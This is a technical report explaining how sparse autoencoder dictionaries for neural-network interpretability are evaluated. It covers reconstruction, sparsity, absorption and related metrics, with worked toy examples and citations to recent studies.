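# Metrics for judging learned concepts in neural networks: what reconstruction, sparsity, consistency, causal impact and utilisation can and cannot show

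## What is a learned concept, and why is it hard to tell a good one from a bad one?

A learned concept is a pattern in a neural network's internal activity that a second model finds through training. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for something a person could name, such as "text in French". In interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, researchers extract thousands of these patterns and then have to separate the good ones from the bad. They have no list of correct concepts to check against, so they rely on indirect scores.

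A network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them on. In a language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own list of activations at every layer. These lists contain much information about the model's computation, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people cannot understand them in raw form.

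In many layers each entry in the list is the output of a single neuron, but one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If every neuron responded to only one thing, researchers could study neurons one at a time and would have little need for other tools.

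In this report, a concept is a property that a person can name. A feature is a direction in activation space that the network itself uses to represent something. A unit is one component that an interpretability tool has learned, and a dictionary is the full set of units learned for one place in a network. Many papers use "feature" or "latent" to mean a unit, but evaluation depends on distinguishing units from features, since a unit may or may not match a feature.

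### More features than dimensions

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis: networks store more features than they have dimensions, where a layer's dimensions are the entries in its list. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the assumption that features are directions and that they add up. If features with directions w₁, w₂, … are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

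A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these directions leaves room for many more features, but the features interfere with one another. When one is active, those with overlapping directions look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

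Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to pass five features of differing importance through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example that can be checked by hand. A single number stores two features, each on or off. It is +1 when only the first is on, −1 when only the second is on, and 0 when neither is on. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are on, because they cancel to 0. If each feature is on for 5% of inputs, independently of the other, this happens on average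 once in 400 inputs, and the decoder recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers 50%, no matter how rare the features are.

None of this proves that large trained networks do the same, and the hypothesis is disputed. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model InceptionV1, a standard example of it. He blames faults in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. He reports that with ordinary architectural improvements and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons in language models contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled,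 a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. That seems compatible with a good deal of superposition, though, because if features are sparse, two that share a neuron should rarely be active on the same input.

There is also evidence that networks do have a definite set of features to find. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units on two large text-embedding models and found that many units in the small dictionaries reappear in all the larger ones. Bricken and colleagues took no side on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The disagreement matters for evaluation because asking whether a unit matches a true feature makes sense only if true features exist.

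### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually build a dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that represents a list of activations using a few active units, then rebuilds the list from them. It normally has many more units than the list has entries. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation samples from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units.

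Write x for the list of activations and h for the list of unit activations. The encoder computes

h = ReLU(E x + e)

E is a table of weights with one row per unit, and e is a list of offsets. Each unit multiplies x by its own row, entry by entry, sums the products and adds its offset. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which is how strongly the unit fires. A unit with zero activation is called silent.

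The decoder goes back the other way:

x̂ = D h + d

Each column of D is a direction, one per unit, and d is another list of offsets. The rebuilt list x̂ is d plus the direction of every firing unit, scaled by how strongly that unit fires. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, say that the activation measures how much of a unit an input uses, while the decoder direction specifies what the unit represents. A unit can read along one direction and write along another, and this mismatch causes several of the problems with metrics.

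Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the original list and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the n units (the L1 norm of h). The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an SAE without the penalty could rebuild its input without disentangling anything, while one with too large a λ turns off units that carry needed information. Designers also fix the length of every decoder direction. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all the activations and doubling the length of all the directions. Some newer designs drop the penalty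 and impose sparsity directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with little total activation, but has no term for whether the units are meaningful. Training therefore relies on the assumption that units which do well on the loss will also correspond to features, and this assumption can fail in principle. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for dictionaries, describes the limiting case of an SAE with infinitely many units, only one of which fires on any input. This SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly, like a lookup table with one entry per input, and offer no insight into the network.

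Other kinds of dictionary are scored in much the same way. A transcoder predicts the output of a network component from its input, whereas an SAE rebuilds one list of activations. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) judges both by how much they damage the network's predictions and by how well verbal descriptions predict when their units fire. For vision, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) compares concept dictionaries on reconstruction error and sparsity across four image models. However, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, caution that tests which change one attribute at a time are harder to run on images, because attributes in pictures rarely change in isolation.

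### Why every score is a proxy

Researchers can check a bird classifier against labelled photographs, but they have no equivalent check for a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). As Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the true features of a language model are unknown, so nobody can directly tell how well an SAE has learned them. Researchers therefore rely on proxy metrics, scores that stand in for a property they cannot measure. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether their autoencoder was working, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but reported finding nothing satisfactory.

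One difficulty is that "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input, which would make a mixture of "cat" and "car" as much a feature as "cat" is, and that seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude any chemical structure that a protein-folding network relies on but nobody has yet recognised. They leaned towards the third, which counts a property if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it, but they conceded that this is slightly circular.

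One option is to have people supply the answers. Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as agreement with human-annotated concepts, and match units to attributes that annotators have marked in images. The annotations provide an answer key, but only for human concepts, so a unit that tracks something real in the network would score zero if the annotators had no label for it.

Another option is to test metrics on artificial data whose true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides activations made from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and likens this degree of crowding to a billion features in a language model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Researchers can then compare each unit with the feature it ought to match. This is probably the cleanest test available, but it has a major limitation because the data were built on the assumption that features are directions that add together.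 Failing on this data would count heavily against a metric, but passing shows only that the metric works when the method's own assumptions hold.

### Four things a good score might mean

Calling a unit "good" can amount to quite different claims, and a score that supports one may say little about another. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from a feature's presence in the activations up to an account of the computation that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. For judging metrics, a coarser division into four is enough. With "text in French" as the concept, the claims are these:

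1. An observer can read the concept from the units. Given the unit activations on a sentence, one can tell whether the sentence is in French. It might take one unit or fifty.
2. A unit matches a feature the network has. The network represents French along some direction, and a single unit fires when that feature is present and writes along that direction.
3. The network uses it. Later layers depend on the feature, so changing it changes the output in the way the concept would lead one to expect.
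4. People can do something with it, such as flagging French text or steering the model away from French.

These can occur without one another. Shi and colleagues note that an observer may be able to decode the values of features while the underlying directions remain impossible to identify, so successful decoding does not establish a match. Failed decoding does not establish that the information is absent either. In the case of two features stored in one number, a linear decoder does badly on information that a nonlinear one recovers almost completely. A unit with an excellent verbal description may also play no part in what the network does next. Zhang and Wang propose five requirements for a dictionary (no duplicate units, full coverage, one concept per unit, no dead units, few active units per input) and state that meeting them is necessary but not sufficient for causal use.

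Practical value is even less closely tied to matching a feature. A filter that reliably catches French text is useful even if none of its units matches any feature, and a unit that matches a feature perfectly might filter French text no better than a simple classifier. So we have to state what claim a metric is meant to support before we can judge whether it works.

### Two dictionaries for the same network

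Suppose a layer has exactly three features, with directions m (mammal), p (pig) and c (car), all of length one and at right angles. It receives ten inputs. Four are dogs, with activation m. Four are pigs, with activation m + p, since a pig is also a mammal. Two are cars, with activation c. Suppose also that we have two dictionaries, each with four units and no offsets.

In the faithful dictionary, one unit reads and writes m, another p, and a third c. The fourth unit never fires. "Reads m" means that the unit's encoder row is m, so the unit responds to however much of m the input contains. On a pig, the mammal unit and the pig unit both fire with strength 1, so the decoder outputs m + p.

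In the absorbed dictionary, unit A reads m − p and writes m. It fires with strength 1 on a dog but does not fire on a pig, because (m − p)·(m + p) = 1 − 1 = 0. Unit B reads √2 p and writes (m + p)/√2, the unit vector midway between the mammal and pig directions. It fires only on pigs, with strength √2, so it adds √2 × (m + p)/√2 = m + p. The car unit and the dead unit are the same as before.

| Input | How many | Activation | Faithful dictionary: what fires | Absorbed dictionary: what fires |
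|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | m | mammal unit (1) | A (1) |
| Pig | 4 | m + p | mammal unit (1), pig unit (1) | B (√2) |
| Car | 2 | c | car unit (1) | car unit (1) |

Both dictionaries rebuild all ten inputs exactly, but only the faithful one has a unit that fires for every mammal. In the absorbed dictionary, A fires only for dogs, so someone who looked through those inputs would reasonably label it "dog", a feature this network does not have. Checking whether A or B fires still recovers "mammal", so the first of the four claims holds but the second fails. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in every language-model SAE it tested.

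The sections below apply each measure to this pair. A measure meant to detect matches with the network's features should give the faithful dictionary the better score, but some do not. The measures fall into five families.

| Family | Plain question |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How much of the network's activity do the units rebuild? |
| Sparsity | How few units are active on one input? |
| Consistency | Does a unit fire for one concept, every time it appears, and would another training run find the same unit? |
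| Causal impact | What happens to the network's output when someone changes the unit? |
| Utilisation | How many of the units ever fire, and how often? |

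## What does accurate reconstruction show?

A dictionary is meant to describe a network's activations, so the most basic check is whether its units hold enough information to rebuild them. Researchers either compare the rebuilt activations x̂ with the original x, or replace x with x̂ in the running network and measure how much the predictions change.

### Comparing the activations

The simplest score is the mean squared error (MSE):

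MSE = average of ‖x − x̂‖²

An MSE of 5 means little by itself, because activations are much larger in some layers than in others. Explained variance corrects for this by dividing by the error of a very crude guess, which is the average activation x̄ for every input:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than guessing the average, and negative for one worse than that. Many papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus this score.

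Suppose a dictionary for the ten dogs, pigs and cars from the previous section has mammal and car units but no pig unit. On each of the four pigs it outputs m instead of m + p, a squared error of 1, so its MSE is 0.4. Always guessing the average would give an MSE of 0.56, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.4/0.56 = 0.29. A dictionary that lacks only the car unit makes the same error on just two inputs, so its explained variance is 0.64. Each dictionary is missing one of the three features, but the one missing the more common feature scores much lower.

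Papers also use different formulas. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error where the formula above uses its average square, so an error that is the same on every input doesn't lower the score. The dictionary without a pig unit scores 0.57 by that formula instead of 0.29.

### Comparing the predictions

A language model's loss (its cross-entropy) is the average of −log(probability), where the probability is the one the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use it to define loss recovered:

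loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (reference loss − original loss)

Their reference loss is the model's loss when every activation at that place is set to zero. A dictionary that always outputs zeros therefore scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.35, and the loss with zeroed activations is 10.0. The dictionary scores 1 − 0.35/7.0 = 95%. If another team instead uses average activations as its reference, which gives a loss of 5.0, the same dictionary scores 1 − 0.35/2.0 = 82.5%.

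The first score means that the reconstruction does 5% as much damage as zeroing, and the second means that it does 17.5% as much damage as averaging. Converting one score into the other requires knowing both reference losses. Both conventions are in use. Shi and colleagues note that SAEBench uses zeros, while Makelov and colleagues argue for averages. Zeros may not always give the more flattering score, because *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zeroing significantly less damaging than averaging in image classifiers.

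Scores can mislead even when the reference is the same, because zeroing a layer that the network barely needs gives a small denominator. Reporting the raw increase in loss alongside the score helps. An increase of 0.35 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 30%, since e^−0.35 ≈ 0.70.

Loss looks only at the token that came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole predicted distribution before and after the replacement:

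KL = sum over all tokens t of P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

The KL divergence compares P, the model's original next-token distribution, with Q, its distribution with the reconstruction in place. It is zero only when the two are identical. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under P, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 under Q. If the first token comes next, the loss is the same under both, but the KL divergence is about 0.04.

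### What a high or low score supports

Both dictionaries in the toy pair reconstruct exactly, so each has an MSE of 0, an explained variance of 1, 100% loss recovered and a KL divergence of 0. None of these four measures can distinguish the faithful dictionary from the absorbed one. Shi and colleagues describe an infinite family of dictionaries that runs from the faithful one at δ = 0 to the absorbed one at δ = 1. One unit reads m − δp and writes m, while the other reads p and writes p + δm. On a pig, the first fires with strength 1 − δ and the second with strength 1, so their outputs sum to m + p for any δ between 0 and 1.

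A perfect score supports the first of the four claims, that an observer can read concepts from the units. The decoder computes x̂ from the unit activations alone, so anything that can be read from x̂ can also be read from the activations, though this may require many units and a complicated rule.

A low reconstruction score is more informative than a high one. If a dictionary reconstructs 60% of the variance in a network's activity, it misses the other 40%, so a researcher who finds no unit for a concept cannot conclude that the network lacks that concept. Reconstruction scores also take little compute and vary little between repeated measurements, so it makes sense to check them first.

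### A test with known features

Researchers often take good reconstruction as a sign that the units match the network's features. They reason that a dictionary with only a few active units per input is unlikely to reconstruct well if its directions are wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this inference on artificial data.

They drew 3,200 feature directions at random in a space of 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. In one version, every feature was active with the same probability, 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities ranged from about 3 in a million to about 6 in 100, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real networks. They trained dictionaries of four designs on each version. Every dictionary had 3,200 units and a target of 20 active units per input (its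 L0), which matched the true number of features and the average number active.

A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some unit's decoder direction was above 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

| Design | How it works | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
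|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the 20 largest activations on each input | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest activations across a batch, so the number per input can vary | 3 features of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Gives each unit its own learned threshold | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Trains nested groups of units, each of which must rebuild the input alone | Almost none | 7–9% |

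With equal frequencies, the three designs that recovered almost no features still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71%, even though TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as the others.

Almost all the features that the dictionaries recovered were among the most frequent, for the same reason that losing the pig unit harmed reconstruction more than losing the car unit. With the probabilities in this test, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, so much of a dictionary's score can come from them. The most frequent 43% account for about 99%. A dictionary that missed all the rest would score almost as well, even if a researcher was looking for one of the missing features.

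Frequency cannot explain the result when all features are equally common. The likely reason in that case is crowding. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, a combination of 20 wrong ones can often approximate the input fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many directions each input can use, which leaves training less room to find such combinations. They doubt that the advantage carries over to real networks, because TopK dictionaries with randomly frozen parts scored nearly as well there as trained ones. That doubt may be too strong, since those scores might not detect better recovery.

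This test is harsh in that it has one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas *SynthSAEBench* has about one for every 23. It is lenient in that its features fire independently, while real ones are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on the SynthSAEBench data, which has correlated and hierarchical features. With 20 active units, TopK explained 90% of the variance and Matryoshka 77%. The average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest unit was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The other two designs fell in between on both measures, so better reconstruction went with better recovery on this data. Even so, Matryoshka recovered the true features poorly while still explaining most of the variance.

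*SynthSAEBench* reports that dictionaries can reconstruct well while recovering features poorly. Matching Pursuit dictionaries, which choose units one at a time and subtract each unit's contribution before choosing the next, had the best explained variance but poor recovery. When the benchmark packed the same features into fewer dimensions, their explained variance went up and their recovery went down, which suggests that they were exploiting accidental overlaps between features. Matryoshka dictionaries had poor explained variance but the best recovery. This conflicts with Korznikov and colleagues, who found Matryoshka the worst of the four designs they tested. The two papers matched units to features by different rules and compared different sets of designs, which may account for part of the disagreement.

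### Variance is not importance

Squared error measures only the size of the reconstruction error in the activations. The error's effect on the output also depends on how strongly later layers respond to its direction. A dictionary trained on squared error can therefore use many units to represent activity that hardly affects the output.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of dictionary trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Ordinary dictionaries were trained on squared error, "end-to-end" dictionaries on the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the reconstruction, and a third kind on matching both the outputs and the activations at later layers. All three also had a sparsity penalty. At layer 6, the ordinary dictionary used 69 active units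 per input and raised the model's loss by about 0.145. The end-to-end dictionary raised the loss by the same amount with 28 units, and the third kind raised it slightly less with 37.

At layer 10, Braun and colleagues mapped the units by direction and found a region with 593 units from the ordinary dictionary and only 2 from the third kind. The units in this region had no obvious common theme, but they pointed partly away from the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. To test whether the model uses this direction, the researchers replaced each activation's component along it with the component from a different input, at every position except the first. This changed the output distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other top 30 principal components.

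The ordinary dictionary had 593 units pointing partly along a direction whose exact value makes almost no difference to the output. That is under 2% of its roughly 33,000 live units, and some of the 593 may represent other things too, since they align only partly with the direction. The squared error could not reveal how little the direction mattered to the output, because reconstructing it well improved the score.

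Judging a dictionary only by the model's output can miss changes inside the model. The purely end-to-end dictionaries kept the predictions close to the original, but the activations in later layers were much further from their original values than with ordinary dictionaries. The model may therefore have been reaching similar predictions through different computations. Braun and colleagues added the third kind of dictionary for this reason, and it kept later activations about as close to the originals as ordinary dictionaries did.

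A single dominant direction can also distort the headline score. Many language models produce massive activations, a few extremely large values that often appear at the first token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put 70 to 99.9% of a middle layer's variance along the first principal component. If w is that component's share of the variance, then

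total unexplained = w × (unexplained on the first component) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

Dictionaries reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so nearly all the unexplained variance is in the other components. If the first component holds a fraction w of the total variance, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained fraction of the total. In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, this factor is about 890. The dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained on it explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

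The size of the effect depends on the model. In Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of dictionaries, the unexplained fraction outside the first component was about 2.1 times the reported one. Leaving out the first token reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen. Delisle and Tan propose removing the component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. This cut the error in the rest of Qwen's activations by about a third, and by 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models they tested. A simpler precaution is to report explained variance with and without the first component.

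Conversely, a small share of the variance can have a large effect. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. One part was built from directions that strongly influence which words the model produces, and held only 6 to 7% of the variance. The other part was the remainder. The researchers then replaced one part with the matching part of another concept. Replacing the small part put the other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. The experiment did not test whether dictionaries miss the small part, but a dictionary could lose it entirely and still have a high explained variance.

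### What the dictionary leaves out

Real dictionaries never rebuild everything, and researchers sometimes call the remainder, x − x̂, dark matter. It could contain several things:

- **Features that the dictionary has not learned.** The synthetic test suggests that these will mostly be rare ones.
- **Activity that is not sparse.** A dictionary with few active units per input is badly suited to a component that is present all the time in many directions.
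- **Features that are not single directions.** A curved arrangement, such as a circle of weekdays, may need many units to approximate.
- **Errors made by the dictionary itself.** The penalty on total activation causes shrinkage, meaning that units fire too weakly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with one unit and one feature of strength 1. With λ = 1 the loss is (1 − h)² + h, which is lowest at h = 1/2, so the unit rebuilds only half of the feature even though its direction is exactly right.

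Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the remainder in dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They found that a linear function of the activation predicted 15 to 72% of the variance in the remainder, depending on the dictionary, and 70 to 95% of the variance in its squared size, so the remainder is not pure noise. They also checked that the function was not mostly undoing shrinkage. They interpret these results to mean that the dictionaries fail to learn large parts of the activation space.

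They then compared the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error. In the middle layers they studied most closely, with the number of active units held roughly fixed, larger dictionaries had a smaller predictable part, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. This would make sense if the predictable part contains features that larger dictionaries learn. New dictionaries trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and their units were harder to interpret. That gap is fairly small, so the evidence for two distinct kinds of error is suggestive at best.

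Each part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its own size, so researchers cannot dismiss the unpredictable part as harmless noise.

Larger dictionaries help only to a degree. Engels and colleagues found that they mostly struggle on the same tokens as smaller ones. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve as

fraction unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of units)^−0.317

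By this formula, a dictionary with 16,384 units leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, and one with a million units leaves about 22%. The constant suggests that nearly 19% would remain however large the dictionary became. But that estimate extends the curve far beyond the measured sizes, and a different kind of dictionary might not have the same limit.

### Three meanings of "unexplained"

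Papers use several figures for how much of a model remains unexplained, and it is easy to confuse them. Shi and colleagues separate three:

| Quantity | What it counts | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Variance left over | The share of variation in the activations that the dictionary fails to rebuild | At most 35% in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Attribution paths through error terms | The share of influence from input to output that passes through the remainder at some point | 39% in an 18-layer model |
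| Prompts left unexplained | The share of prompts for which researchers found no satisfying explanation | About three quarters of those tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku |

The second quantity comes from attribution graphs, which map how units influence one another on a single prompt. The graph includes error terms for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. A path from input to output counts as explained only if it avoids every error term, so longer paths are less likely to count even if each step is equally accurate.

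Ameisen and colleagues compared ordinary transcoders, which each cover one layer, with a cross-layer transcoder, whose units can write to many layers at once. The explained share of paths rose from 37% with the ordinary transcoders to 61% with the cross-layer one, but most of this improvement seems to come from shorter paths rather than more accurate steps. The average path shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3, while a related score for single steps rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. As a rough check, 0.78 to the power 3.7 is 0.40 and 0.80 to the power 2.3 is 0.60, both close to the reported shares.

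The third quantity depends on human judgement, and the researchers who reported it said it was hard to quantify precisely. It also depends on things no dictionary covers. These graphs hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so they cannot show why the model moved information from one token to another. A prompt whose answer depends on that step could remain unexplained even if the dictionary rebuilt every activation perfectly.

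## What does sparsity show, and can a dictionary be too sparse?

Researchers report sparsity alongside reconstruction because a dictionary could rebuild a network's activations perfectly and still use thousands of units for every input. The standard measure is L0, the average number of units with non-zero activation on one input, which for a language model is one token. A dictionary with 65,000 units and an L0 of 40 rebuilds a typical token's activations from about 40 directions.

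### Counting and controlling active units

L0 is awkward to train on directly because a unit's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the unit fires. The L1 penalty, λ times the total activation, is a smoother substitute. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) calls it the classical approximation to an intractable problem.

The L1 penalty also causes the shrinkage described in the previous section. A unit with exactly the right direction fires too weakly by λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the unit for a feature of strength 0.1 does not fire at all. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested trained dictionaries for this shrinkage. They kept the decoder and the choice of active units fixed and adjusted the strengths to minimise reconstruction error. In dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, the strengths rose on average. In TopK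 dictionaries, which have no such penalty, the adjustments had no upward bias.

TopK training sets L0, the number of active latents, to the same value for every token, which Gao and colleagues think is probably suboptimal. BatchTopK sets only the average across a batch, so the number can vary between tokens.

L0 counts a barely active unit the same as a very active one. "Effective sparsity" corrects for this by counting how many units, starting from the strongest, carry a given share of the total activation. If five units fire with strengths 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1, L0 is 5, but the strongest two carry 75% of the total and the strongest four carry 95%. A large gap between L0 and the 75% count means many of the active units contribute very little.

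### Two reasons to want sparsity

One argument is that sparsity should favour the true decomposition. Suppose a network has two orthogonal unit-length features, f and g, and, for simplicity, that units can have negative activations. Units along f and g can reconstruct every combination of the two features, but so can units along (f + g)/√2 and (f − g)/√2. If each input contains only one of the features, the true dictionary uses one unit per input and the rotated dictionary uses two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as the intuitive reason why a sparsity penalty can turn an arbitrary set of directions into candidate features.

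The argument holds only if f and g sometimes appear separately. If they always appear together, the activation is f + g. The rotated dictionary reconstructs this with one unit and the true dictionary with two, so the sparser dictionary is the wrong one.

The mathematical guarantees are also narrow. Donoho and Elad proved that a description is the unique sparsest one if it uses fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 directions, where μ is the largest cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. In the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, a feature's similarity to its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, so μ is at least that large and the guarantee covers at most three active features, while the data have 34 on average. Recovery might still succeed, because this is a worst-case bound, but the theorem also assumes a known dictionary, whereas an SAE has to learn one.

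The other argument for sparsity is that a person explaining what a network represents on one token has to read a description of every active unit, which is manageable for forty units but not for four thousand. Gao and colleagues found some support for this using automatic explanations built from short token patterns, which fitted best when the dictionary had many units in total and few active at once. But a unit can be easy to read without matching a feature, so this argument supports the dictionary's usefulness to people and provides little evidence of its accuracy.

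### The limiting case

Both arguments fail at the extreme of sparsity, which is the lookup-table dictionary that Karvonen and colleagues describe, with infinitely many units and only one active on any input. Twenty features that switch on and off independently, each at a fixed strength, have about a million combinations. Twenty units could describe them all, but a dictionary with an L0 of 1 would need about a million units, and we couldn't tell from any of them that the inputs were built from the same twenty features.

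Ordinary training objectives push dictionaries towards excessive sparsity when there are units to spare. Dorrell (2026) explains why in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. If two units with different directions fire on an input, a single unit pointing along their sum can replace them with less total activation, just as one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. With enough units, a dictionary can minimise the loss by giving every data point its own unit.

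### Absorption, step by step

The two toy dictionaries for dogs, pigs and cars show the same pressure on a small scale. The family of dictionaries described in the previous section runs from the faithful one at δ = 0 to the absorbed one at δ = 1, and all of them reconstruct perfectly.

On a pig, the mammal unit fires with strength 1 − δ. The pig unit writes along p + δm, and with that direction scaled to length one it fires with strength √(1 + δ²). The total activation on a pig is

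1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

The penalty is 2 at δ = 0, about 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and about 1.41 at δ = 1. Every small increase in δ lowers the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so nothing stops training from reaching the absorbed dictionary.

| Average per input | Faithful | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 |
| L0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Total activation (L1) | 1.4 | 1.17 |

The absorbed dictionary is sparser by both measures and reconstructs equally well, so anyone choosing between the two dictionaries on these scores would pick the wrong one. It is also the limiting case, since each of the three kinds of input has its own unit.

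Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C2R* that the problem isn't specific to the L1 penalty. Under TopK, absorption replaces two active units with one, which frees a slot for another unit that can reduce error elsewhere.

Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a small training experiment with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made a single change, so that a feature present in 5% of inputs occurred only alongside another present in 25%. The SAE learned a unit for the more common feature that did not activate when the rarer one was present. The other two features were unaffected.

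Dorrell shows more generally that in an optimal dictionary trained with an L1 penalty, no unit fires only when another unit is also firing. Such a dictionary therefore can't contain both a "labrador" unit and a "dog" unit that fires on every dog, unless the two have the same direction. Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of units. He did find violations when he ran the same SAE on French text or computer code, which were unlike its training data. So if a dictionary has units for breeds but none for dogs in general, we can't infer that the network lacks a general dog feature, because the training objective would have removed the general unit even if the network had one.

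### Measuring absorption in a language model

To detect absorption in a real model, researchers need a concept whose correct answers they know. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word, and prompted Gemma-2-2B to spell. Their procedure for each letter was:

1. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the first letter from the model's activations.
2. Find the unit, or small group of units, that best identifies the letter.
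3. Collect the words on which the probe is right but all of those units are silent.
4. On these words, estimate how much each active unit contributes to the model's preference for the correct letter over the others. Count a case of absorption if one unit contributes far more than any other and its direction partly matches the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly as starting with the letter.

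In one dictionary, a unit for words starting with S detected them fairly well overall but did not fire on "short", where a unit for that specific word fired instead. The "short" unit's direction had only about a fifth of the main unit's similarity to the S probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting the "short" unit to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. That effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the unit, which is good evidence that the unit was carrying the letter information.

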